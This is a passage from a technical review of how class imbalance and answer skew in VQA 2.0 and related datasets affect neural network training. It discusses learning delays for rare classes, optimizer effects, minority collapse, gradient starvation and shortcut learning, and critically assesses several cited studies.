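This comparison is good evidence that unequal gradients caused the delay, because the data and the network stayed the same. The theorems assume smooth losses but do not require a linear network. The main ones cover two classes, and the appendix has a version for more. Francazi and colleagues warn that C follows the class sizes only early in training. A hard class can also produce a large gradient, so the number of examples does not determine the whole course of learning.

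Networks usually learn from small random batches rather than from the whole training set at once. With such batches, rescaling alone did not remove the drop. A batch may contain only a few minority examples, so their average gradient can point in a poor direction even if its length is right. Drawing the same number of examples from each class for every batch removed the drop.

More recently, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) confirmed and measured the delay in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They reduced one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and left the others at 5,000 images each. They recorded when a network reached 90% accuracy on all training images and when it reached 90% on the reduced class. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, reached the second point 292% later than the first when the class kept 1% of its images, 164% later at 10%,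 and 113% later at 30%. At 80% there was no delay. Larger networks generally had shorter delays, but these figures are averages over only three runs.

The delay also varied between datasets with similar imbalance. It was 416% for high-income women in a census dataset and 45% for bluish satellite images, although each group made up about 3% of its training data. As with the network-attack dataset of Mustapha and colleagues, class sizes alone do not predict how badly a minority is affected.

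Bachoc and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They prove that if the minority contributes little to the loss, each solution for the full dataset lies close to one that fits the majority alone. The proof applies to nonlinear networks if the curvature of the loss meets certain conditions. In an experiment with a 3% minority, they first trained a ResNet-18 on the majority alone and then continued on all the data. Its weights changed by only about 0.6% of their overall size, but this took 469 epochs on average. Gradients near the majority-only solution are tiny, so training that stops when overall accuracy looks good can stop before the network has learned the minority.

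### Thousands of rare answers and the choice of optimizer

VQA 2.0 has two very common answers, "yes" and "no", and thousands of rare ones that together cover most of the questions. Kunstner and colleagues study this kind of distribution, which they call heavy-tailed class imbalance. It is typical of language modeling, where a model predicts the next word from a vocabulary with a few very common words and many rare ones.

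One of their experiments has a skew much like that of VQA 2.0. They took ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made each new class by copying existing images and adding a small barcode in the corner. The old classes made up half of the data and the new classes the other half. An old class was about 1,000 times as common as a new one, which is close to the ratio between "yes" and the average non-polar answer. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam, a widely used alternative, made progress on both halves.

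Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the update to a weight depends much less on how large its gradient is, and therefore less on how common the class is. A simplified problem in the paper shows how class frequency affects gradient descent without this division. Each class has one weight, and every step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − απₖ, where α is the step size and πₖ is the class's frequency. With the frequencies of VQA 2.0, a step size of 1/0.19 brings the weight for "yes" to its best value in one step, but the weight for the average rare answer needs about 660 steps to cover half the distance. A much larger step size would make the weight for "yes" overshoot further each time.

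Kunstner and colleagues also prove how fast the loss of each class falls in a linear softmax model where all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss of a class falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where t is training time. Under sign descent, a stand-in for Adam that uses only the direction of each gradient, it falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class. The model has no bias terms, so the loss of every class falls from the start. In experiments with a bias, the loss of rare classes first rose, as it does for non-polar questions in the second row of the table above.

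Gradient descent still learned common classes faster than rare ones when every step used the whole training set, so small batches did not cause the difference. Imbalance alone was not enough to cause it, because gradient descent learned rare and common classes equally fast when the examples shared almost no features. The early preference for frequent labels also vanished with Rubruck and colleagues' separated digits.

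These results matter for VQA because Jolly and colleagues trained their model with Adamax, a variant of Adam. On its first step, Adamax changes every bias by the same amount. The biases for "yes" and "no" still rise and the bias for the average rare answer still falls, but the 1,600-fold difference in speed applies only to gradient descent. A model trained with Adamax should therefore learn rare answers sooner than we would expect from the gradients alone.

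Adam-like methods may not remove the delay entirely. In preliminary experiments with AdamW, another variant of Adam, Bachoc and colleagues found that the minority class still needed a comparable proportion of extra training. This is compatible with the finding of Kunstner and colleagues, who compared training loss across thousands of classes, because Bachoc and colleagues measured when one small class reached a given accuracy. Neither group trained a VQA model, so it is still unclear how strongly Adamax changes the order of learning on VQA 2.0.

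### When rare classes become indistinguishable

Longer training does not always enable a network to learn rare classes as well as common ones. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes an effect called minority collapse. The last layer of a network has a list of weights, or weight vector, for each class. With ten equally common classes and long training, these vectors spread out evenly, at angles of about 96° to one another. The rarer some of the classes are, the closer together their vectors end up. Beyond a certain imbalance the vectors coincide, and the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities on any input.

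Networks are often trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Separating two rare classes requires some weight but lowers the loss on only a few examples, so beyond some point, separating them adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

Fang and colleagues prove that the vectors of the rare classes converge as the imbalance grows without limit. Their proof uses a simplified model that keeps only the last layer of the network and lets each training example's features take any values within an overall size limit. They then trained full networks with weight decay on photographs and pictures of clothing, and the vectors of the rare classes coincided once the imbalance was large enough. In another test, they kept five or six examples per rare class and added examples of the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, test accuracy on the rare classes had fallen, although the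 number of rare examples had not changed.

Later work on similar simplified models specifies when collapse occurs. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derive an exact threshold that depends on the strength of the weight penalty and the class sizes. If all classes grow while their ratio stays the same, the effect of the imbalance fades, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is less harmful when the rare classes have many examples. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives an exact threshold for a version whose features cannot be negative, and shows that too strong a penalty makes all classes collapse.

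Two papers from 2026 extend these results. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* proves that collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related examples and different features to unrelated ones. The proof guarantees collapse once one class is common enough, but collapse may begin well before that point. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* proves that averaging the loss within each class, and then across classes, restores the even arrangement at the minimum of the loss. Collapse therefore depends on how much each class counts in the loss, not only on how few examples it has.

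In VQA 2.0, "yes" is nearly 1,000 times as common as the average answer other than "yes" or "no", so some of the rarest answers could be affected. But these other answers did not collapse completely in the models that Goyal and colleagues tested. MCB scored 51% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, which it could not have done if it gave thousands of answers the same probability.

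## Does the excess of yes/no answers do harm in itself?

The large share of yes/no questions in VQA 2.0 seems to do little harm by itself. When Jolly and colleagues left these questions out of training, accuracy on the others rose by only 0.2 points. The skew of answers within each type of question is a more serious problem. In *Loss re-scaling VQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020) blame this skew for the language prior. The two conclusions are compatible, because the share of yes/no questions can change without making the answer to any one question easier or harder to guess.

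### Training with and without yes/no questions

Jolly and colleagues expected the excess to do harm. They reasoned that a network might use more of its capacity for yes/no questions just because they come up so often in training. Published models did score higher on yes/no questions than on others, but that is weak evidence for this explanation, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among thousands.

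To test the idea, they rebuilt the model that won the 2017 VQA challenge and treated it as two parts. A base network combines the question and the photograph into 512 features, and a small classifier uses those features to score the candidate answers.

They trained one network on all questions and two more from scratch, one on yes/no questions only and one on all other questions. If the mixture did harm, each specialised network should beat the joint one on its own kind of question. Finally, they froze the base of each specialised network and trained a new classifier on top of it for the other kind of question.

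| Base network trained on | Classifier trained on | Accuracy on polar questions | Accuracy on non-polar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | All questions | 80.4% | 51.4% |
| Polar | Polar | 79.6% | not tested |
| Non-polar | Non-polar | not tested | 51.6% |
| Non-polar | Polar | 75.8% | not tested |
| Polar | Non-polar | not tested | 28.7% |

The network trained only on non-polar questions scored 0.2 points higher than the joint one, and the network trained only on polar questions scored 0.8 points lower. Jolly and colleagues report one score per setup and no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. They conclude that the imbalance does no measurable harm, and that weighting the classes or drawing balanced batches is unlikely to help a model like theirs.

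### How often a question gets the wrong kind of answer

Jolly and colleagues also counted how often the joint network answered "yes" or "no" to other kinds of questions, and how often it gave some other answer to a yes/no question. The figures are shares of all validation questions.

| | Network gave "yes" or "no" | Network gave another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polar question | 37.59% | 0.11% |
| Non-polar question | 0.77% | 61.53% |

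Non-polar questions make up 62.30% of the total, so about 1.2% of them received a polar answer. Only about 0.3% of polar questions received a non-polar one. The error rate is therefore about four times as high in the direction of the frequent classes, but errors are rare in both directions.

Answering "yes" or "no" to non-polar questions lowered the network's overall accuracy by at most 0.77 points. The network scored only 51.4% on non-polar questions, so nearly all of its mistakes there were confusions among the other 3,127 answers.

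Guo and colleagues report the same kind of error in models that answer "yes" to a "how many" question, and suggest that the frequency of "yes" alone may be the reason. This would be a direct effect of P(A), but by Jolly and colleagues' count it affects few questions, at least when the test data resemble the training data.

A network can avoid these errors by reading only the question, because "how many" rules out "yes" and "is there" rules out "green". A network that ignored every photograph could therefore produce nearly the same table. The table also groups "yes" and "no" together, so it cannot show a bias toward either.

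### What the comparison leaves out

The nearly equal scores of the joint and specialised networks are evidence that the two kinds of question do not interfere with each other in training, but they do not show that any of the networks used the photographs. The validation set of VQA 2.0 has similar answer frequencies to the training set, so the networks could have received these scores if they had all guessed from the wording of the questions to the same extent.

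Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, trained a question-only model, which receives no image, on VQA 2.0. On the validation set, it scored 67.95% on yes/no questions, 30.97% on number questions and 27.20% on the rest. The joint network of Jolly and colleagues scored about 12 points more on yes/no questions, so it probably used the image for some of them. Part of the gap may come from its newer design.

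The same 2017 paper split VQA 2.0 again so that the answers to each question type have different frequencies in training and testing. Guo and colleagues ran UpDn, the design that Jolly and colleagues had rebuilt, on both versions. It scored 80.59% on yes/no questions in the ordinary validation set and 42.31% in the new test set. A model can therefore score 80% on yes/no questions while relying heavily on their wording.

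Separate training also reduces the amount of training data. Leaving out the polar questions removes 38% of the examples, and some of those may teach the network things it can use on other questions. If the excess of "yes" and "no" did a little harm and the extra examples did as much good, the scores would be equal. A cleaner test would keep the number of training examples constant and vary only the share of polar questions.

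Jolly and colleagues call the specialised networks an "unbiased upper bound", but the answers to non-polar questions are still heavily skewed after the polar questions are removed. Joint training could also reduce accuracy on rare answers with little effect on the average. If the rarest answers accounted for 5% of non-polar questions and joint training lowered accuracy on them by 4 points, the average for non-polar questions would fall by only 0.2 points, which is the difference they observed.

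### Whether polar questions teach the network to answer others

The paper's title, *P ≈ NP*, refers to the experiments with exchanged classifiers. The network must recognise a glass to answer either "Is the woman holding a glass?" or "What is the woman holding?", so features learned from one question might help with the other. Jolly and colleagues compare the resulting 28.7% accuracy on non-polar questions with the accuracy of about 0.03% expected from guessing at random among 3,127 answers.

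Random guessing is a very weak baseline. The question-only model's overall score of 43.01% implies that it scored about 28% on non-polar questions as a whole, and the exchanged classifier did hardly any better, at 28.7%. The classifier's features carry information about the question as well as the photograph, so it could have learned which answers tend to follow which wording. Its score is therefore poor evidence that visual knowledge transfers from polar questions to others. The evidence for transfer in the other direction is better, because the exchanged classifier scored 75.8% on polar questions, about 8 points more than the question-only model.

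To find out which non-polar questions the polar features could answer, Jolly and colleagues searched the polar questions for each of the 3,127 non-polar answers. About 74% of those answers appeared in at least one polar question. They called the 500 answers that appeared most often "well covered". Accuracy was 40% on non-polar questions with a well-covered answer and 14% on the rest. They conclude that polar features can be used to answer non-polar questions as long as the polar questions deal with the same concepts.

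Another possible explanation is that the well-covered answers are more common, which makes them easier to guess. For 40% and 14% to average 28.7%, the 500 well-covered answers must account for about 57% of the non-polar questions. A well-covered answer would then be, on average, about seven times as common as one of the other answers. Comparing well-covered and poorly covered answers of equal frequency would show how much coverage matters.

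Research on image classification supports the more modest claim that imbalance need not damage the features a network learns. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) reports that networks trained on ordinary, imbalanced data can recognise rare classes well after adjustments to the classifier alone. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that retraining the classifier with balanced classes improves accuracy on rare ones even when the first-stage loss already accounted for class frequencies. In these studies, imbalance largely harms the classifier. Jolly and colleagues did not test a rebalanced classifier, so rare answers in VQA might still benefit from one.

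### The case for imbalance within each question type

Guo and colleagues treat each question type as an imbalanced classification problem of its own. In their invented example, the answer to 80% of "how many" questions in the training set is "2", and the answer to 4% is "4". They define two kinds of mistake:

| Correct answer | Network's answer | Loss | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" (frequent) | "4" (rare) | Large | Hard mistake |
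| "4" (rare) | "2" (frequent) | Small | Easy mistake |

A small loss produces a small gradient. If answering "2" when the correct answer is "4" adds little to the loss, each training step does little to correct the mistake, and more training will not help much. This is the proposed explanation for why a network keeps giving a frequent answer even when the photograph plainly shows something else.

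To check the idea, they trained UpDn until its loss stopped improving, fixed its weights and ran it on the training questions again. For "how many" and "what color" questions, they recorded the loss for each combination of correct and predicted answer, using the same number of cases for every combination. They report that hard mistakes had much larger losses than easy ones. They then repeated the analysis without questions, on photographs of seven people who appeared with different frequencies in a face-recognition dataset and on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. They report similar patterns in both.

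Guo and colleagues also tracked gradients during training. The gradients kept growing in the part of UpDn that encodes the question, but shrank considerably in the layer that produces the answer scores. They infer that the language prior comes from the question encoder, not the answer layer.

### Problems with the losses and gradients

The paper is inconsistent about which mistakes produce larger losses. By its definition, answering "2" when the correct answer is "50" is an easy mistake with a small loss. But its discussion of the results describes answering "2" instead of "50" or "100" as a hard mistake with the highest losses. Its account of the face experiment has the same reversal, describing large losses when the network mistakes a rarely pictured person for one pictured more often.

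We would expect the reversed version from a network that relies on frequencies. If it gives "2" a probability of 80% and "4" a probability of 4%, it always answers "2". When the correct answer is "4", the cross-entropy loss is large, at −ln 0.04, or about 3.2 nats. The loss would be small only if the network had given "4" a fairly high probability, just below that of "2". If the discussion is right and the definition wrong, the network makes these mistakes even though each one has a high loss, perhaps because there are few of them.

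The number of mistakes matters because the gradient is a sum over examples. Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of every combination, which made the losses easier to compare but removed the information about which mistakes influence training most. They also left out correct predictions, reasoning that these have no loss. But cross-entropy is zero only when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, and at 60% the loss is still 0.51 nats.

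The results on faces and CIFAR-10 suggest that the pattern is a general effect of imbalance. Those tasks involve no wording, so they cannot explain why a VQA network relies on the question's wording in particular.

The gradient sizes could also have other explanations. A large gradient in the question encoder shows that the loss is sensitive to the encoder's weights, but not what the encoder is learning. It could be learning to tell apart questions that need different parts of the photograph. UpDn gets its image features from an object detector trained beforehand, so no image encoder is being trained that could be compared with the question encoder. And with Adamax, a common optimizer for UpDn, a larger gradient does not always mean a larger update.

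The claim that the question encoder is to blame is also hard to reconcile with research on image classification, where adjusting the classifier alone was enough. But the tasks differ, and a question encoder may learn useful features while also passing on cues for guessing. Keeping a trained encoder fixed and retraining only the answer layer on balanced data would help settle whether the encoder is at fault. If the language prior largely disappeared, the encoder could hardly be its main cause.

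### Why both conclusions can hold

The overall frequency of an answer depends on which questions people ask and on how often each question has that answer:

P(A) = Σ_Q P(Q) × P(A|Q),

where P(Q) is the share of question Q in the dataset. When Jolly and colleagues left out the polar questions, P(Q) fell to zero for those questions and rose by a factor of about 1.6 for all others. P(A|Q) stayed the same for every question that remained. The joint network and the non-polar one saw the same "how many" questions with the same answers, so both could learn to guess "2" equally well. A comparison between them cannot detect the problem that Guo and colleagues describe.

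Conversely, adding or removing yes/no questions would not solve that problem. If they made up only 5% of the dataset, a network could still answer "yes" to a question whose answer is "yes" 98% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues' experiment with complementary pairs supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion better than the gradients do, because MCB's accuracy on balanced polar questions rose although the share of polar questions stayed the same. The pairs also evened out "yes" and "no" overall, so the experiment does not completely isolate P(A|Q). But it changed the training data, whereas Guo and colleagues based their diagnosis on measurements of networks trained on skewed data.

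### Distribution bias and shortcut bias

The language prior may have more than one part. In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish distribution bias from shortcut bias. Distribution bias is the frequency of each answer within a question type, such as the share of "2" among answers to "how many" questions. Shortcut bias is the link between a specific question and its answer, which they capture with a question-only model. Both depend on the question, so they belong to P(A|Q) and are distinct from the overall excess of "yes" and "no".

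Han and colleagues tested a network that received the photograph but not the question, so it could not learn any link between wording and answer. LMH, a training method that discounts answers that are common for the question type, still improved the network's accuracy by a large margin on the redivided version of VQA 2.0. RUBi, which adjusts training with a question-only model, made the accuracy much worse. Partly from these results, they conclude that LMH's gains come mainly from penalising common answers. A higher score on this test therefore does not prove that a network has become better at using the photograph.

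They then built a method, Greedy Gradient Ensemble, that can remove either bias or both. It first has a simple model predict the answer from the bias alone, then trains the main network on what that model fails to predict. In the softmax version, the main network's target for the correct answer is 1 minus the probability that the biased model gave it, so the network learns mostly from questions the biased model gets wrong. For example, if the biased model gives "yes" a probability of 98%, the target is 0.02 when "yes" is correct and 0.98 when "no" is correct.

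The table gives accuracy on the redivided test. The sigmoid version scores each answer separately, while the softmax version makes the answers compete.

| Bias removed | Yes/no questions, sigmoid | All questions, sigmoid | All questions, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.01% | 39.89% | 41.37% |
| Distribution | 70.75% | 48.27% | 53.98% |
| Shortcut | 48.17% | 43.72% | 52.98% |
| Both | 87.35% | 57.12% | 56.25% |

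With sigmoid, removing both biases raised overall accuracy by 17 points, more than the 8 and 4 points from removing each alone. Han and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two biases are complementary. With softmax, the separate gains were about 13 and 12 points but the combined gain was only 15, so the two gains largely overlapped.

Some overlap is expected, because a model that reads the whole question also reads its opening words and can learn the answer frequencies for that question type. The distinction is therefore more useful for describing two levels of detail in P(A|Q) than for separating independent causes. Under sigmoid, correcting only for the coarser level, the answer frequencies for each question type, raised accuracy on yes/no questions by almost 28 points without changing the number of yes/no questions.

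## When does a skew become a lasting shortcut?

Networks learn frequent answers first, but this would matter little if they later came to rely on the photograph. A shortcut tends to last when its cue is easy to extract and the exceptions are few enough for the network to memorise. A larger skew usually makes a lasting shortcut more likely, but not always. Chou and Hoang (2026) report in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that their small networks learned the true rule more often when the shortcut was right for 90% of the training examples than when it was right for 50%.

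### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. If "yes" is the answer to 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock", that wording has a predictivity of 98%.

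To vary a feature's prominence separately from how well it predicts the class, the researchers built artificial datasets with two equally common classes. Each example started from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut feature matched it 90% of the time or less. The researchers multiplied each number by a scaling factor and spread it over 100 input values in a fixed pattern. A larger factor made a feature more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicted the class.

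Both features carry information, so even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more the networks relied on it than an ideal classifier would. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear steps than in linear ones.

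They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Under several approximations, such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

a × μ,

where a is the scaling factor and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, for a feature whose spread within a class is 1. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 at 85% and 0.25 at 60%. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would therefore outweigh the core feature once its scaling factor was about 1.24 times as large. One that is right only 60% of the time would need a factor about five times as large. Linear networks have no such preference for the more available feature.

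Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the type of bird to different degrees. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much further than an ideal classifier's would. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on these images. These changes made the background less prominent, so the improvement is good evidence that availability matters in addition to predictivity.

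The opening of a question is probably a highly available cue, although Hermann and colleagues did not test written questions. The opening comes from a small set of common phrases and is always in the same place, whereas a clock in a photograph can be small and appear anywhere. When the wording also predicts the answer well, using the photograph can reduce the loss only slightly further, so availability and predictive power both favour the shortcut.

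### Gradient starvation

The term *gradient starvation* comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

The gradient from an example shrinks as the network's probability for the correct class rises. Suppose every training picture of a boat shows both a hull and water. Once the network gives "boat" a probability of 99% because of the water, each picture contributes one-fiftieth as much to learning about hulls as it did at 50%. The hull is still a good cue, but learning to use it would barely reduce the training loss.

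Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by the state of the network at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where zⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature j and sᵢ is the strength of feature i. In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the other. They prove that this happens with two overlapping features of unequal strength in a two-class problem, for networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related proof for the early part of training, in which a simplified network learns a frequent, strong spurious feature faster than the core feature.

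Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift of the crescents made it just possible to separate them with a straight line, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularisation methods did not change this.

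In another experiment, networks learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in coloured images. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. An ordinary network reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images. Penalising large output scores raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 68.4%, although the researchers tuned the penalty on the test data. The penalised network still learned the colour cue, but with less confidence, so shape could outweigh colour.

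Gradient starvation explains why examples that fit the shortcut stop teaching the network about other features, but not what happens to the exceptions. If the answer to 98 of 100 questions is "yes", the other two still produce large gradients, which could in principle push the network to use the photograph.

### Why a perfect feature can lose

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a network can also fit the exceptions without learning the intended rule. They consider tasks in which a stable feature completely determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information and a network could reach zero training error without it.

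Their explanation depends on the margin, which is positive when a prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent continues to increase the margins after the network classifies every training example correctly. In a linear model, the weights then approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

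The solution with the smallest weights may be one that uses the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut feature is ten times as large as the stable one, only ten training examples contradict the shortcut, and every example also contains 1,000 random noise values. The stable feature alone needs a weight of 1. The shortcut needs a much smaller weight, and many tiny weights on the noise can correct the ten exceptions, because each exception has its own noise pattern. The squared weights of the shortcut solution, including those on the noise, add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

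Puli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 training examples, 298 noise values and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time. A linear model got every training example right but scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was still worse than chance after 50,000 epochs. The training loss was about one billionth, so the model had not failed to train. Its accuracy was about 90% on new examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% on new exceptions. The model had used noise to fit the exceptions in the training set, which did not help it classify new ones.

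They prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut feature is large enough, and there are enough noise values. The proof covers only linear models, but they report the same failure in a neural network.

If margins are the cause, a loss that discourages unequal margins should help, because a rule based only on a perfect feature can give every example the same margin. Four such losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs each. One of the four was the penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues, which Puli and colleagues argue works by evening out the margins. They point to a linear example of their own, where the penalty helps even though an assumption behind the starvation theory fails.

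VQA fits this account only in part. Annotators sometimes disagree, so the question and photograph do not always determine the answer. They nearly do when the photograph is clear and the question is simple, such as "Is there a clock?", but even then a network could learn to guess from the wording and memorise the exceptions.

### Model size and the number of exceptions

A network can memorise exceptions only if it is large enough. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when networks grow beyond the size needed to fit every training example. They divided the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, and weighted the loss so that each group counted equally.

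On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with being female, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group exceeded 60%. Without the weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks favour the solution that requires the least memorisation. Suppose a shortcut is right for 2,700 of 3,000 training examples, while a noisy core feature is right for 2,400. A network that relies on the shortcut must memorise 300 examples, compared with 600 if it relies on the core feature. If the shortcut is right for only 1,500 examples, the core feature requires less memorisation.

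Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues agree with this. When the majority groups made up 90% of 3,000 examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were balanced, large models did better than all the small ones. Larger models did harm only if the shortcut was also informative enough compared with the core feature. For a linear model, Sagawa and colleagues prove that a solution based on the shortcut can have weights that grow only with the number of exceptions, while the weights of any solution based on the core feature alone grow with the size of the whole dataset. Their main theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one.

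*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that a small subset of a network's neurons memorises information about minority groups, and that suppressing this memorisation during training significantly changes accuracy on those groups.

### A case where a larger skew helped

Chou and Hoang found that balance had the opposite effect in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The network had to determine whether their sum was even or odd, but it could often guess correctly from whether the largest number was even or odd. This shortcut fails for the list 3, 8, 12, 5, 7, because the largest number, 12, is even but the sum, 35, is odd.

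The spurious ratio r is the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label. At r = 0.5, the shortcut is no better than chance. Chou and Hoang trained networks on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs and tested them on 2,048 lists for which the shortcut was always wrong. They tested each network every 100 epochs and counted a run as a success if the network got all 2,048 lists right in any of these tests.

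The networks had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads in each layer. An attention head computes how much weight to give each number in the list. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded for each setting.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
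| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut trapped the smallest networks but helped those with two layers. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the largest, the success rate of the two-layer, two-head networks rose from 0% to 67% and then 77%.

At r = 0.9, the two-layer networks first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the contradictory lists wrong. Many later learned the true rule, after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs. The networks trained at r = 0.5 had no useful shortcut, but they still failed to learn the true rule.

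### Whether larger gradients explain the result

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut has to saturate before a network can replace it. At r = 0.9, the network soon gets the majority of examples right with high confidence, so their gradients almost vanish. The remaining 10% still produce large gradients, which then push the network towards the true rule. Francazi and colleagues had seen a similar sequence with imbalanced labels, where the network began to learn the minority only after the majority's gradient had shrunk.

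At the end of training at r = 0.9, contradictory examples produced an average gradient about 9 times as large as other examples did in one-layer, one-head networks, and about 17 times as large in two-layer, two-head networks. At r = 0.5, the two average gradients were about the same size.

The one-layer, one-head networks, however, had a ratio of 9 and never learned the true rule, so a ratio of 9 does not mean that the minority outweighs the majority. Their two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Since the majority has nine times as many examples, a minority gradient nine times as large only cancels the majority's, as we would expect in a network that has stopped changing. The ratio of 17 is also hard to interpret, because most of those networks had already learned the true rule when the ratio was measured. Chou and Hoang suggest that the change of rule made the majority's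 gradient shrink further.

Their attention measurements show more directly that successful networks abandoned the shortcut. At r = 0.9, the two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for those that failed. The trapped one-layer, one-head networks put 99% there. These are correlations, and Chou and Hoang leave to future work the interventions that could establish the cause.

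Another explanation is that a network learns part of the true rule by learning the shortcut. To use the parity of the largest number, it must learn which numbers are even and which are odd, and it needs the same information to compute the parity of the sum. Without a shortcut, this information is hard to learn, because four of the five numbers give almost no clue to whether the sum is even. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads' output separated even from odd numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks with r = 0.9, the value was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, but with r = 0.5 it was only 0.29 at the corresponding point.

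Results from an easier version of the task also fit this explanation. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks learned the true rule from balanced data (r = 0.5). The skew may therefore help only when a network cannot find the rule without it.

### How far the result carries over

Chou and Hoang repeated the experiments with three labels, using the remainder of the sum after division by 3 as the label. The shortcut was the remainder of the first number after division by 3, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, 0% at r = 0.33 and 90% at r = 0.5. The shortcut helped about as much when it matched the label less often than chance as when it matched more often, presumably because it carries information about the label in both cases.

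A second layer helped less consistently. When the shortcut came from the largest number instead, two-layer networks succeeded in at most 27% of runs, while one-layer, one-head networks reached 50% at r = 0.5.

With a stronger weight penalty, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues' results do not contradict Chou and Hoang's, because the experiments differ in how hard the true rule was to learn. Sagawa and colleagues' simulated core feature was noisy but as easy to learn as the shortcut, so large models gained little from using the shortcut when the groups were balanced. In Chou and Hoang's main task, the true rule was so hard to learn that balancing the groups removed the only easy starting point. Chou and Hoang's "larger" networks were also tiny, with just two layers.

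The skew in these experiments is between groups, since even and odd sums are about equally common. It is more like a skew in P(A|Q), where "yes" is usually right for a particular wording, than the large overall share of "yes" and "no" answers. Skewed labels can also create shortcuts through coincidence, as Hackstein and Bender (2025) explain in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*. If a class has only n examples, an irrelevant yes/no feature has the same value in all of them with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. For ten examples that is 1 in 512, so about 20 of 10,000 irrelevant features would appear to identify the class. Examples of the majority class can expose such coincidences.

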